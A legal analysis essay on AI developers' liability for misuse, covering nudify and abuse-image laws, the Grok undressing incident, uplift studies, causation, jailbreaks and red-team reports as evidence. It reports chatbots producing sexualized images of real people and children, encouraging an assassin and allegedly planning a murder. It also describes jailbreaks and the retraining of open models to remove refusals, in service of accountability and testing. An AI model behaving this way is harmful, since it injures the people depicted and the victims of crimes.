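The prosecution of Roman Storm shows how hard it can be to apply such ideas to software. Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, a mixer that pools many people's cryptocurrency so outsiders can't easily tell whose money comes out. People used it for ordinary privacy and to hide stolen funds. In 2020 the founders made the central software unalterable, so they could no longer stop anyone from using it, but they kept running a website that made it easier to use.

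On 6 August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It couldn't agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. The government said that criminals had moved more than $1 billion through the service, and that Storm knew they included North Korean hackers but kept running the service and profiting from it. Victims of hacks had written to ask for his help. Prosecutors also showed the jury a picture of him in a T-shirt with a washing machine on it. Storm's lawyers said that he had built a lawful privacy tool and had no control over the people who misused it.

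The conviction required knowledge, because the government relied on a part of the law that covers moving money the defendant knows to be the proceeds of crime. The jury deadlocked on the other two charges, but that doesn't show it found knowledge without intent, because jurors don't give reasons and a deadlock isn't an acquittal. In September 2025 Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In March 2026, before the judge had ruled, prosecutors asked to retry him on the two deadlocked charges. By then, a senior Justice Department official had said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime.

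Prosecutors didn't need a tester in the case against Storm, because anyone could see stolen money being transferred into Tornado Cash. Investigators did test Bitcoin Fog, another mixer, by having an undercover agent tell the service that his bitcoin came from selling ecstasy. It mixed the bitcoin anyway. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of its operator, Roman Sterlingov, in a ruling on where the government could try him and on the forensic evidence that linked him to the service (Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*). The agent's message could help to prove knowledge because he sent it to the people running the service, whereas a red-teamer who types "I am a drug dealer" into a chatbot sends it only to the model.

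### AI models made for child abuse images

Making sexual images of children with AI was already a crime in the UK, but having a model fine-tuned to make them was not, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders take ordinary image models, train them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the resulting models. One anonymous webpage linked to models of 128 named victims.

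Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which has equivalents for Scotland and Northern Ireland, makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt "a thing for use for creating, or facilitating the creation ..." child sexual abuse images. It also covers possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing "made or adapted for use" in this way. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. In late August 2026 the offence was not yet in force and had no start date.

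The factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and that it targets people who optimize models for abuse images. The Act contains no exemption for developers. A company with a general image model would have to rely on the words "for use" and argue that it made the model for images such as birthday cards, whatever else people could make with it. That seems the natural reading, but a court might give the factsheet little weight, and the definition lacks the word "primarily", which limits the cybercrime convention and the American drug law.

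A red-team result could help to show that someone had adapted a model, especially if testers compared it with the original. It could also defeat the defense available to a person accused of possessing or supplying a generator, who must prove that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. A website owner would struggle to prove this if he had received a tester's report about one of the models on his site. But the report wouldn't turn a general model into a generator, because the prosecution must still prove what somebody made or adapted the model for.

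#### Permission to test

A test that succeeds in producing these images can itself be a crime. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, told the House of Lords that the law either blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce such material or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. Companies therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed.

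Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that give authorized testers a defense. *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, a government press release, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers have no defense under it until ministers make the regulations and authorize them.

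The section lists two purposes for testing. The first is to investigate whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and the second is to test whether people could use it to create such material. Parliament therefore treated what a technology was made for and what it can be used for as different questions, which is a good argument against a prosecutor who offers a harmful output as proof that a general model is an abuse-image generator.

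### "Nudify" tools

A nudify tool turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Most laws on these images punish the people who use the tools. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026), found that a range of countries punish sharing sexually explicit deepfakes of adults, and that a smaller but growing number punish creating them. In England and Wales, it has been an offence since 6 February 2026 to create one without consent or to ask someone else to, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*.

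Since 29 June, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has also made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer something "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the accused had done so. The maximum sentence is three years. In October the Home Office published guidance for police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

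This is easier to prove than section 3A because the supplier's private beliefs don't matter. An app called "Undress Her" would fail the legal test whatever its owner claimed to intend. A general image editor is harder to classify, and a reasonable person might look at its menus, sample pictures and advertising. Results from testing the product would be most persuasive if the tester had only pressed a button that the company provided.

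The supplier has a defense if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such images without the subject's consent. Red-team results would be central to this defense, as they are in a negligence case, but here the company bears the burden of proof. In the worked case, a rival's model withstood the experts ten times better and refused only five more lawful requests in 1,000. If those figures were for fake nudes instead of bank messages, the company would struggle to show that it had taken *all* reasonable steps. A company that had never tested its model would probably do even worse, because it couldn't say whether its steps worked.

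The testing power doesn't cover this offence. Ministers can protect an authorized tester who creates fake intimate images, but not one who turns an ordinary model into a nudify tool to study it. Unless ministers add this offence to the list the power covers, the second tester would have to argue that a reasonable person would see it as research.

The European Union has chosen a regulatory ban, backed by fines, instead of a new crime for suppliers. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to add nudify tools and abuse-image generators to the AI Act's prohibited practices, and gave companies until 2 December to comply. The ban covers systems whose purpose is to make such images, and systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent users from making them. A harmful output obtained with an ordinary prompt is weak evidence of purpose but could be strong evidence that reasonable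 measures were missing.

American states differ in what they require:

- Tennessee made it a felony in 2025 to knowingly produce, possess or distribute technology specifically designed to create AI-generated child abuse images. This is a design test, so a general model's occasional failures shouldn't meet it.
- California strengthened its civil law from January 2026. Among other things, a company that keeps providing services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what the site does can face a presumption that it acted knowingly. A tester can therefore create knowledge by sending the company his results.
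- A bill introduced in Minnesota's senate in 2025 focused on what the product does. It barred anyone who controls a website or app from letting users nudify pictures of identifiable people, whatever the product's main purpose. Under a rule like that, one successful test with an ordinary prompt would be close to proof of a violation.

### Grok's image editing

xAI's chatbot Grok is a general model that writes code and answers questions about history. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to other people's photographs and asking Grok to undress the people in them. Grok posted the edited pictures in public. Many showed women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and some showed children.

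In January 2026 the UK regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Ofcom and the Commission were enforcing duties to control illegal content, so they didn't need to prove that Grok was a criminal tool. French prosecutors, who searched X's Paris offices in February, were investigating possible complicity in distributing child abuse images, among other offences.

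If a court did have to decide whether Grok was a criminal tool, the answer would depend heavily on what it counted as the tool. Grok as a whole has far too many lawful uses to qualify. The answer could be different for its picture-editing feature, because there is evidence of how people used it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that about 65% of the images Grok made over 11 days were sexualized, while the New York Times put the share at about 41% over nine days. The difference could matter under a "primary use" test like the one in *Posters 'N' Things*, because only the first figure is above half. But neither figure measures the share of unlawful images, since both include pictures that the subject may have agreed to.

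A prosecutor would have good reason to treat the feature separately from the model, because xAI chose to let people edit a stranger's photograph in a public reply. That made it easy to humiliate the person pictured, and the same model would have done much less harm in a private window without photo editing. A button marked "remove clothes" would have shown that xAI wanted people to undress others, but this feature also removed red-eye and changed backgrounds, so its design doesn't show that.

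xAI's response is better evidence of its attitude than the feature's design. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify, but it also meant that xAI was charging for a feature it knew people were abusing. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes.

Reuters reporters then uploaded photographs of themselves and their colleagues to Grok and told it that the people in them had not consented. Grok made sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 later in the month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests. Because the reporters used plain language, recorded their failures and tested competing models, their results are much stronger evidence of weak safeguards than a single jailbreak. They would seriously weaken any claim that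 xAI took all reasonable steps, though they don't prove that xAI made Grok for this purpose.

A Dutch court relied on a similar test in March. Offlimits, a group that campaigns against online abuse, asked for an order to stop Grok from undressing people in the Netherlands. xAI argued that it had taken effective measures and that nobody could prevent all abuse. But Offlimits had got Grok to make a nude video of a real person shortly before the hearing, so the court doubted that the measures worked. It granted the order, with a penalty of €100,000 a day. One success was enough because xAI had claimed its measures were effective, and because the court was deciding whether to order it to do better, not whether to punish it for a crime.

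Britain's nudify offence came into force too late to cover the images made in January. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence about what xAI supplied after 29 June, and a new test of the later version would be more useful than the Reuters results. The government may also widen the law. On 2 December the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on what further action it should take against online image abuse (*Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026)).

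## Linking the capability to the injury

A person who sues over an injury has to prove that the defendant caused it, whereas prosecutors can convict the supplier of a nudify tool even if nobody has used it. A developer therefore owes nothing to someone whom a fraudster would have cheated without the model, even if the developer knew for months that the model could write fraud messages and carelessly did nothing.

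Courts divide causation into two parts. A company's conduct is a *factual cause* of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. It is also a *proximate cause* if the injury is the kind of harm that made the conduct wrongful.

### What would have happened otherwise

In a negligence case, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the company had been careful. A careful company would usually still have offered a chatbot, but with better safeguards. The plaintiff therefore has to show that the missing precaution would have stopped this particular output, and that the wrongdoer would have failed without that output.

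In the worked case, the first filter would have stopped two thirds of the frauds, but perhaps half of the fraudsters it stopped would have written the message themselves. The chance that the filter would have saved any given victim is 2/3 × 1/2, or one in three. A victim must show that the filter would more likely than not have saved her, so she would lose with only these averages. Evidence about her own fraudster could change the result. If his conversations with the chatbot include three clumsy drafts that he asked it to replace, he probably couldn't have written a convincing message alone.

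The second victim complains that the company left the fraudster's account open after 10 May. Closing it would have made no difference if the fraudster had saved the message from his first fraud and sent it again. He might also have opened another account, as Jesse Van Rootselaar did after OpenAI deactivated her first one.

California's courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* traces this test to *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). The test helps a plaintiff when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the injury alone, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. It seldom helps a plaintiff whose injury would have happened even if the company had been careful.

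### How researchers measure uplift

A model can answer technical questions better than most experts without being much use to a beginner. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work he couldn't otherwise do.

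Red-teaming doesn't usually establish the link between a model's capability and an injury. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and rarely include a baseline for what people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. In the worked case, the experts got 30 usable fraud messages from the model, but nobody measured how many they could have written in the same time without it.

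To fill this gap, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people working alone, the model working alone and people working with the model. They measure uplift as a ratio:

*U* = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

If *U* is 1, the model made no difference. If nobody can do the task without the model and somebody can with it, *U* is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability.

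When *U* is a ratio of success rates, a court can use it to estimate a rough probability of causation. Among people who succeeded with the model, the share who would have failed without it is about 1 − 1/*U*, provided the model didn't cause anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. This share exceeds half only if *U* is above 2. Some American courts use the same reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals, and want evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk.

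#### A trial that found little effect

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked their answers.

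Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, which would make it the cause of roughly 30% of the AI group's successes. That is too low for a plaintiff with no other evidence. But the plausible range for that ratio was 0.74 to 2.62, and at the top the share would be 62%. The trial therefore didn't prove that the models were useless. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming safety from such a result test whether the effect is small enough not to matter, instead of just reporting that it wasn't statistically significant.

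The result may also be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 used the right pieces of DNA and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a developer shouldn't cite the 2025 trial to show that its 2026 model gives no uplift.

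#### A study that found a large effect

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on written questions and computer tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Most of the AI users reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

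This is strong evidence that AI helps novices answer hard biology questions, but a correct answer causes injury only if someone acts on it. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so testing the models alone would have overstated what these novices could get from them.

The two results are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. If so, uplift may be easier to prove for hacking or fraud, which criminals carry out mostly on computers, than for a biological attack. The review also suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. A plaintiff should therefore look for a study of people like the one who harmed her.

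#### Expert-level answers without uplift

An Amazon study may be the most useful for a judge, because it measured both the quality of the model's instructions and whether they improved people's plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 people with limited scientific training planned hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a model that Amazon had not yet released, and others had only the internet. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them.

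The model passed the researchers' threshold for expert-level instruction in all four fields. In the chemical field, the experts rated 69% of what they assessed as expert-level. But people with access to the model produced materially better plans only in the radiological field. A lawyer could fill a complaint with the model's alarming chemical output, even though the study detected no improvement in the science of the chemical plans.

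The grades are the experts' estimates, because nobody carried out the plans. Amazon retrained the model and updated its content filters before wider release, and a retest no longer found material uplift. The radiological result is therefore good evidence of what Amazon knew about the earlier version, but it does little to show that the released product helped anyone.

### When the same information was public

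OpenAI said after the Florida State University shooting that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) similarly argues that the chatbot seems to have given neutral information in response to questions that didn't obviously show murderous intent. On causation, the argument is that the gunman could have learned the same things elsewhere.

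The argument that the person could have found the information elsewhere is strong for a single fact, such as when a student union is busiest, which any student could learn by walking past at lunchtime. But the court has to decide what the person *would* have done without the model, and someone who could have found the information in a library might never have gone there.

Making a task easier can therefore make a difference. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI successfully grew cells about six days sooner than people without it. Those participants had signed up for 39 four-hour sessions, whereas an angry man at home may give up much earlier, or calm down, if his first few searches get him nowhere.

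Ease also affects how much harm one person can do. In a stalking suit, a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. Her complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), refers to "a volume and speed that would not otherwise have been possible". He could probably have written one such report himself. If he would have stopped at one without the model, the model may have caused the harm done by the other reports.

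A model can also tailor public facts to a particular crime. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for killing her husband and getting away with it. Such a plan would be new even if every fact in it were online. The judge should compare the plan with what the woman typed and with what she could easily have found. The public-information defense still holds if the chatbot only listed facts, but if it selected the method and adapted it to the husband's habits, the defense covers only the underlying facts.

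Encouraging a user is different from giving them information. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told his companion on the chatbot app Replika that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. He later broke into royal grounds with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), the judge who sentenced Chail found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he committed the crime. The judge did not decide whether Replika's maker was responsible.

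Uplift studies can't detect whether a model makes a person more willing to cause harm, because the researchers tell participants what to attempt. The studies measure only whether the model makes participants more able to do it.

Encouragement can be hard to prove too, since someone who talks to a chatbot about killing may already have made up his mind. In the suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, the complaint quoted by Courthouse News alleges that ChatGPT accepted "every seed" of his delusional thinking and built on it. The best evidence would be dated conversations and messages to other people. If he had described the whole conspiracy to his friends before he mentioned it to ChatGPT, the chatbot probably didn't create the delusion, though it may have made it worse. The court let the suit go ahead without deciding what caused the killing.

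#### When another chatbot would have helped

A developer may also argue that the user could have got the same help from a competitor's model. Reflection made a similar comparison before releasing its model Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, another company's model, did. Reflection concludes that neither model gives material uplift, but it also calls the study not statistically significant. A comparison between two models also can't show that both are harmless, because they might be equally helpful.

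In its defense to the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI has described Van Rootselaar's use of other tools. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, she complained that the new version of ChatGPT repeatedly steered her towards safety, and wrote that she would switch to other AI tools. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. That drop could weaken the link to the shooting if she did most of her planning later, but it would matter little if ChatGPT had already given her what she needed. The same report mentions a *Mother Jones* article that said ChatGPT had advised her on making a 3D-printed gun, so the plaintiffs would have to show that this advice contributed to the attack.

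If courts accepted this defense too readily, every developer could blame the others, and the victim would recover nothing from any of them. A judge should at least want evidence about the particular user. A message saying that a rival model has already given him the same plan is much more persuasive than the mere existence of rival models.

### When a user's crime breaks the chain

Suppose the model in the worked case writes a fake bank message, and the fraudster runs over a pedestrian while driving to a meeting about it. He might never have been on that road without the message, so the model is a factual cause of the accident. The company still isn't liable to the pedestrian, because the danger of fraud messages is that people lose their money, and a road accident falls outside that danger.

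Harder cases arise when a second person deliberately does wrong. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910), a railroad's tank car derailed and spilled gasoline into a street, and a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable for the explosion if he had been lighting a cigar, but not if he had started the fire on purpose, reasoning that a railroad need not anticipate arson.

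But a crime doesn't break the chain of causation if the defendant's carelessness was its failure to guard against such a crime. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), a school had not properly secured its chemicals. Two teenage employees stole some and left them in the bushes, where an eight-year-old boy found them and was badly burned. New York's highest court upheld the verdict against the school authorities. The theft didn't excuse them, because schools lock up chemicals to stop young people from taking them.

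A company that omits a reasonable fraud filter is in much the same position as the school. If the law required it to guard against fraud by its customers, it can't escape liability by pointing out that a customer committed fraud. The case is different if a customer asks for an ordinary letter to his landlord and later uses its polite phrases in a blackmail note, because blackmail isn't the risk that a company should have in mind when its model drafts such a letter.

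The same reasoning applies to suicide. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI argued in the Raine case that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation. They have been readier to make exceptions when the defendant was responsible for protecting the person from suicide, and the Raines would have to show that OpenAI had a comparable responsibility to its users.

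How the court describes the risk matters here, as it does for duty. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses a proposal that courts treat AI failures as foreseeable in general, even when nobody could have predicted the particular failure. Yao thinks this helps to establish a duty but doesn't settle how to divide the blame between the user and the developer. Many states let a jury divide it by percentage, so the criminal may still bear most of the responsibility even after a finding that the crime didn't break the chain of causation.

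A California law, AB 316, doesn't allow a developer to defend itself solely by saying that the AI acted by itself, even if the model did something that neither the user nor the developer wanted. The developer can still dispute causation, for instance by showing that the user's crime was outside any risk the developer should have guarded against.

### Whether only a sophisticated jailbreak should excuse the developer

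One possible rule would excuse a developer only if the user needed a sophisticated jailbreak. The rule is appealing because a company whose safeguards fail against a simple trick hasn't done much to stop bad requests. It would also reward companies for making their models harder to jailbreak.

But a jailbreak's sophistication is a poor guide to whether the developer could have foreseen its use. Suppose the developer's own red team finds an elaborate jailbreak in March, and the developer leaves it unrepaired until a criminal uses the same one in June. The developer could hardly claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. It would have a better excuse if the criminal had used a simple trick that no competent tester had thought of.

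The rule is also unclear about whose skill counts when a criminal copies an expert's jailbreak from a forum. For causation, the judge should consider what the person who did the harm had to do. On that view, a sophisticated jailbreak becomes ordinary once it circulates widely.

A simple prompt doesn't always mean the developer was at fault either. People have ordinary reasons to ask when a student union is busiest, and a careful company would let its chatbot answer unless something else in the conversation suggested an attack. Under the proposed rule, the company would have no excuse even if answering was reasonable.

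Krook describes a jailbreak as a good reason to doubt that the developer intended the crime, since the user had to get around the developer's safeguards. He thinks the developer could still be negligent if it foresaw the crime and had no safeguards. This distinction seems right, and a developer whose safeguards were unreasonably weak could also be negligent. The difficulty of the jailbreak should count as evidence of how foreseeable the misuse was and how careful the developer had been, but it should not decide the case by itself.

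The user's skill can also affect factual cause. Someone who can invent a new jailbreak can probably write his own fake bank message, so the model may have added little to his fraud. That inference doesn't work for a crime that needs different skills, because an expert in jailbreaking may know nothing about virology.

### An ordinary prompt, a jailbreak and a retrained model

Suppose three fraudsters send the same fake bank message. The first simply asked a hosted chatbot for it. The second jailbroke the chatbot. The third used a model that its developer had released for anyone to download, after somebody had retrained it to stop refusing. Their victims suffer the same loss but have different cases against the developers:

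| Route | The developer's control | Alteration | Where the blame tends to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | It can filter answers, watch for misuse and close the account | None | On the fraudster and, if the request was plainly harmful, heavily on the developer too |
| Jailbreak | The same, though the user has got past at least one safeguard | The user evaded a safeguard but left the product as it was | More on the fraudster, unless the jailbreak was known or easy to find |
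| Retrained open model | Almost none after release | Somebody changed the model itself | Mostly on the fraudster and whoever retrained it, unless the release was careless |

The developer still controls a hosted model after a jailbreak succeeds. Krook notes that in November 2025 Anthropic identified Chinese hackers who had jailbroken Claude and used it against about thirty targets, succeeding in a few cases. In 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The responsibility of a company with this power doesn't end with the jailbreak. If it could have detected the fraudster after his first ten messages, the victim of his hundredth message can argue that the delay caused her loss.

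The developer of an open model can't cut off a user like this. It can also argue that the retraining was an intervening act. Often the fraud was a second, separate act, because the person who removed the safeguards may never have met the fraudster. Causation is also harder to prove. Krook points out that an open model may not require a user account, and that the original prompts can be very difficult to find. Without the prompts, the victim may be unable to show that the fraudster used this model.

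These difficulties don't excuse a careless release. The developer chose to give up control of the model, knowing that others could remove the safeguards. If retraining was one of the dangers that made the release careless, then retraining doesn't break the chain of causation, just as the theft didn't in *Kush*. The court should then focus on the tests the developer ran before release on a version without safeguards, and judge the decision to release by what those tests showed at the time.

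The victim must still show that the release made a difference. If the fraudster could already have downloaded another model that wrote equally good messages, he would probably have used that one. She has a much better case if this was the first open model able to do what he needed, or if he had tried the older ones and failed.

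## Test results as evidence in court, and the effect on testing

To judge whether a developer released a model carelessly, a court needs to know what the developer's tests had shown. Developers publish only some of their results, so an injured person usually has to get the rest in discovery. Each side in an American case can demand unprivileged information that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case, according to the law firm White & Case. K&L Gates' *Litigation Minute* (2026) adds that this can include an AI system's prompts, outputs and activity logs.

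In the worked case, a fraud victim could reasonably ask for the red team's report, the messages about it and the records of all 1,000 expert attempts, including the 970 that failed. A judge would probably refuse a demand for every test the company had ever run.

### What lawyers can keep confidential

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Work-product protection is weaker because a judge can order disclosure of the facts if the other side badly needs them and can't reasonably get them elsewhere. A plaintiff might meet that standard if the company had run the only test of a model version it later deleted.

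Some companies therefore ask lawyers to run their red-teaming. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke think privilege would probably apply if lawyers direct the tests to advise on legal compliance. Most courts look at the primary purpose of a communication, so a lawyer's check of a hiring tool for unlawful discrimination has a good claim to privilege, unlike routine performance tests that a lawyer sits in on.

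After a data breach, Target ran one investigation for business reasons and a separate one for its lawyers, and a court protected the second from disclosure. Capital One's lawyers also commissioned a consultant's report on a breach, but in 2020 a court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit.

Most red-teaming looks more like Capital One's report, since developers need the results to decide whether to release a model and how to protect it. Even a law firm's tests can have mixed purposes. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) reports that the firm's lawyers also look for reputational risks in clients' chatbots, and that testing has reduced unwanted outputs. A plaintiff could argue that these are business purposes.

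Privilege can also make testing less useful. Eichen and colleagues advise companies to show privileged results only to the few employees who need them, and to tell regulators and the public as little as possible, because disclosure can waive the privilege. Limiting access this way can keep the results from engineers building the next model, who might have learned from them. And if the company tells a jury that it tested thoroughly, it can't withhold the report that would show whether it did.

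Privilege also doesn't protect the underlying facts. The plaintiff's lawyer can ask the head of safety under oath whether she knew on 1 March that the model could write bank fraud messages. She has to answer even if she learned it from a privileged report, though privilege may still keep the report's wording from the jury.

A company can lose attorney-client privilege over communications in which its lawyers advise suppressing research. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings about harm to teenagers in order to limit the company's liability. She ordered Meta to disclose the communications under an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta said the discussions were routine and that nobody had destroyed any findings.

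Companies have sometimes asked for a broader "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would cover any honest review of their own failings. It dates from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about patient care. Courts have rarely accepted it since. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman sought the minutes of his ship's safety committee, and a federal appeals court refused to protect routine safety reviews from before an accident. It reasoned that companies already have enough incentive to conduct them, above all to avoid accidents and lawsuits. The privilege is therefore not a reliable protection for a developer's red-team reports.

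### What a jury may hear

Once the plaintiff has the report, she can usually put it in evidence. The rule against hearsay doesn't exclude a company's own statements when the opposing party offers them. It also doesn't exclude a harmful output if she offers it only to show that the model produced it.

An outside tester normally testifies as an expert. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling the tester must show that the testimony probably rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. This will be hard to show if the tester kept only the best transcript and deleted the failures. The testimony must also fit the question in dispute. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court explained that an expert on the phases of the moon can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night,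 unless there is scientific support for the link. Similarly, the 900 successes without safeguards can help a jury decide what the model can write, but not how often customers received fraud messages.

Even if a test transcript is reliable, jurors who read that a chatbot encouraged a tester posing as a suicidal user may want to punish the company, whatever the legal question is. The judge can exclude the transcript if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. More often, judges admit such a transcript for one purpose and tell the jury to ignore it for others. If the tester obtained it a year after the injury, for example, the judge could admit it as evidence of a defect but not of what the company knew at the time.

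#### Later fixes and Rule 407

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company takes a measure after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, a company might leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would be taken as an admission of fault. The plaintiff can still use the fix for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company says it wasn't.

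The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in question. Suppose the company in the worked case added its narrower filter on 20 May. The first victim, who lost her money on 2 May, couldn't use the filter to prove carelessness, but the second could, because she lost hers on 24 May.

The rule generally doesn't cover the tests that led to a fix. After a helicopter crash, Bell Helicopter ran a stress test on the part that had failed. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed the test into evidence because finding a flaw is not a remedial measure. If a developer reproduces a jailbreak after an injury and then blocks it, the rule may therefore keep the jury from hearing about the block, but not about the test that reproduced the jailbreak.

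State rules can differ. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability, so plaintiffs suing OpenAI there may be able to cite its later fixes as evidence of a defect.

### Meta's internal research in front of juries

Two trials of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show the effect internal research can have in court. New Mexico sued the company in December 2023, after state investigators opened accounts for imaginary children and strangers sent those accounts sexual material. This was a kind of test, and it showed what happens to users better than most jailbreaks do, because the strangers were real.

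The state also had Meta's own findings. Court papers unsealed in January 2024 cited an estimate from a 2021 internal presentation that 100,000 children a day were sexually harassed on Meta's platforms, for example with pictures of adults' genitals. According to MLex, the state argued at trial that Meta's public assurances about teenagers' safety conflicted with its internal research, much of which the company had kept secret. Jurors examined a large amount of internal correspondence and reports on child safety (PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*).

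The jury had to decide two claims under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. The first concerned misleading statements "knowingly made". New Mexico's courts count a statement as knowingly made if the company would have recognized it as misleading by using reasonable diligence, so constructive knowledge is enough. The second concerned unconscionable practices, such as taking grossly unfair advantage of people's inexperience. Civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation require more, because the violation must be *wilful* (Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*).

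On 24 March 2026, after about six weeks of trial, the jury found that Meta had deceived the public and acted unconscionably towards minors, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Hit With $375 Million Verdict in New Mexico Child Safety Case* (2026). The jury counted 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty to each, for a total of $375 million. The state had asked for at least $2 billion, which would have required 400,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal (TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* (2026)).

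The judge then heard a second phase without a jury. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) reports that he ruled Meta's platforms a public nuisance, rejected its Section 230 defense and ordered Meta to pay $567 million for young people's mental health, bringing the total to $942 million. He also ordered five years of supervised reforms.

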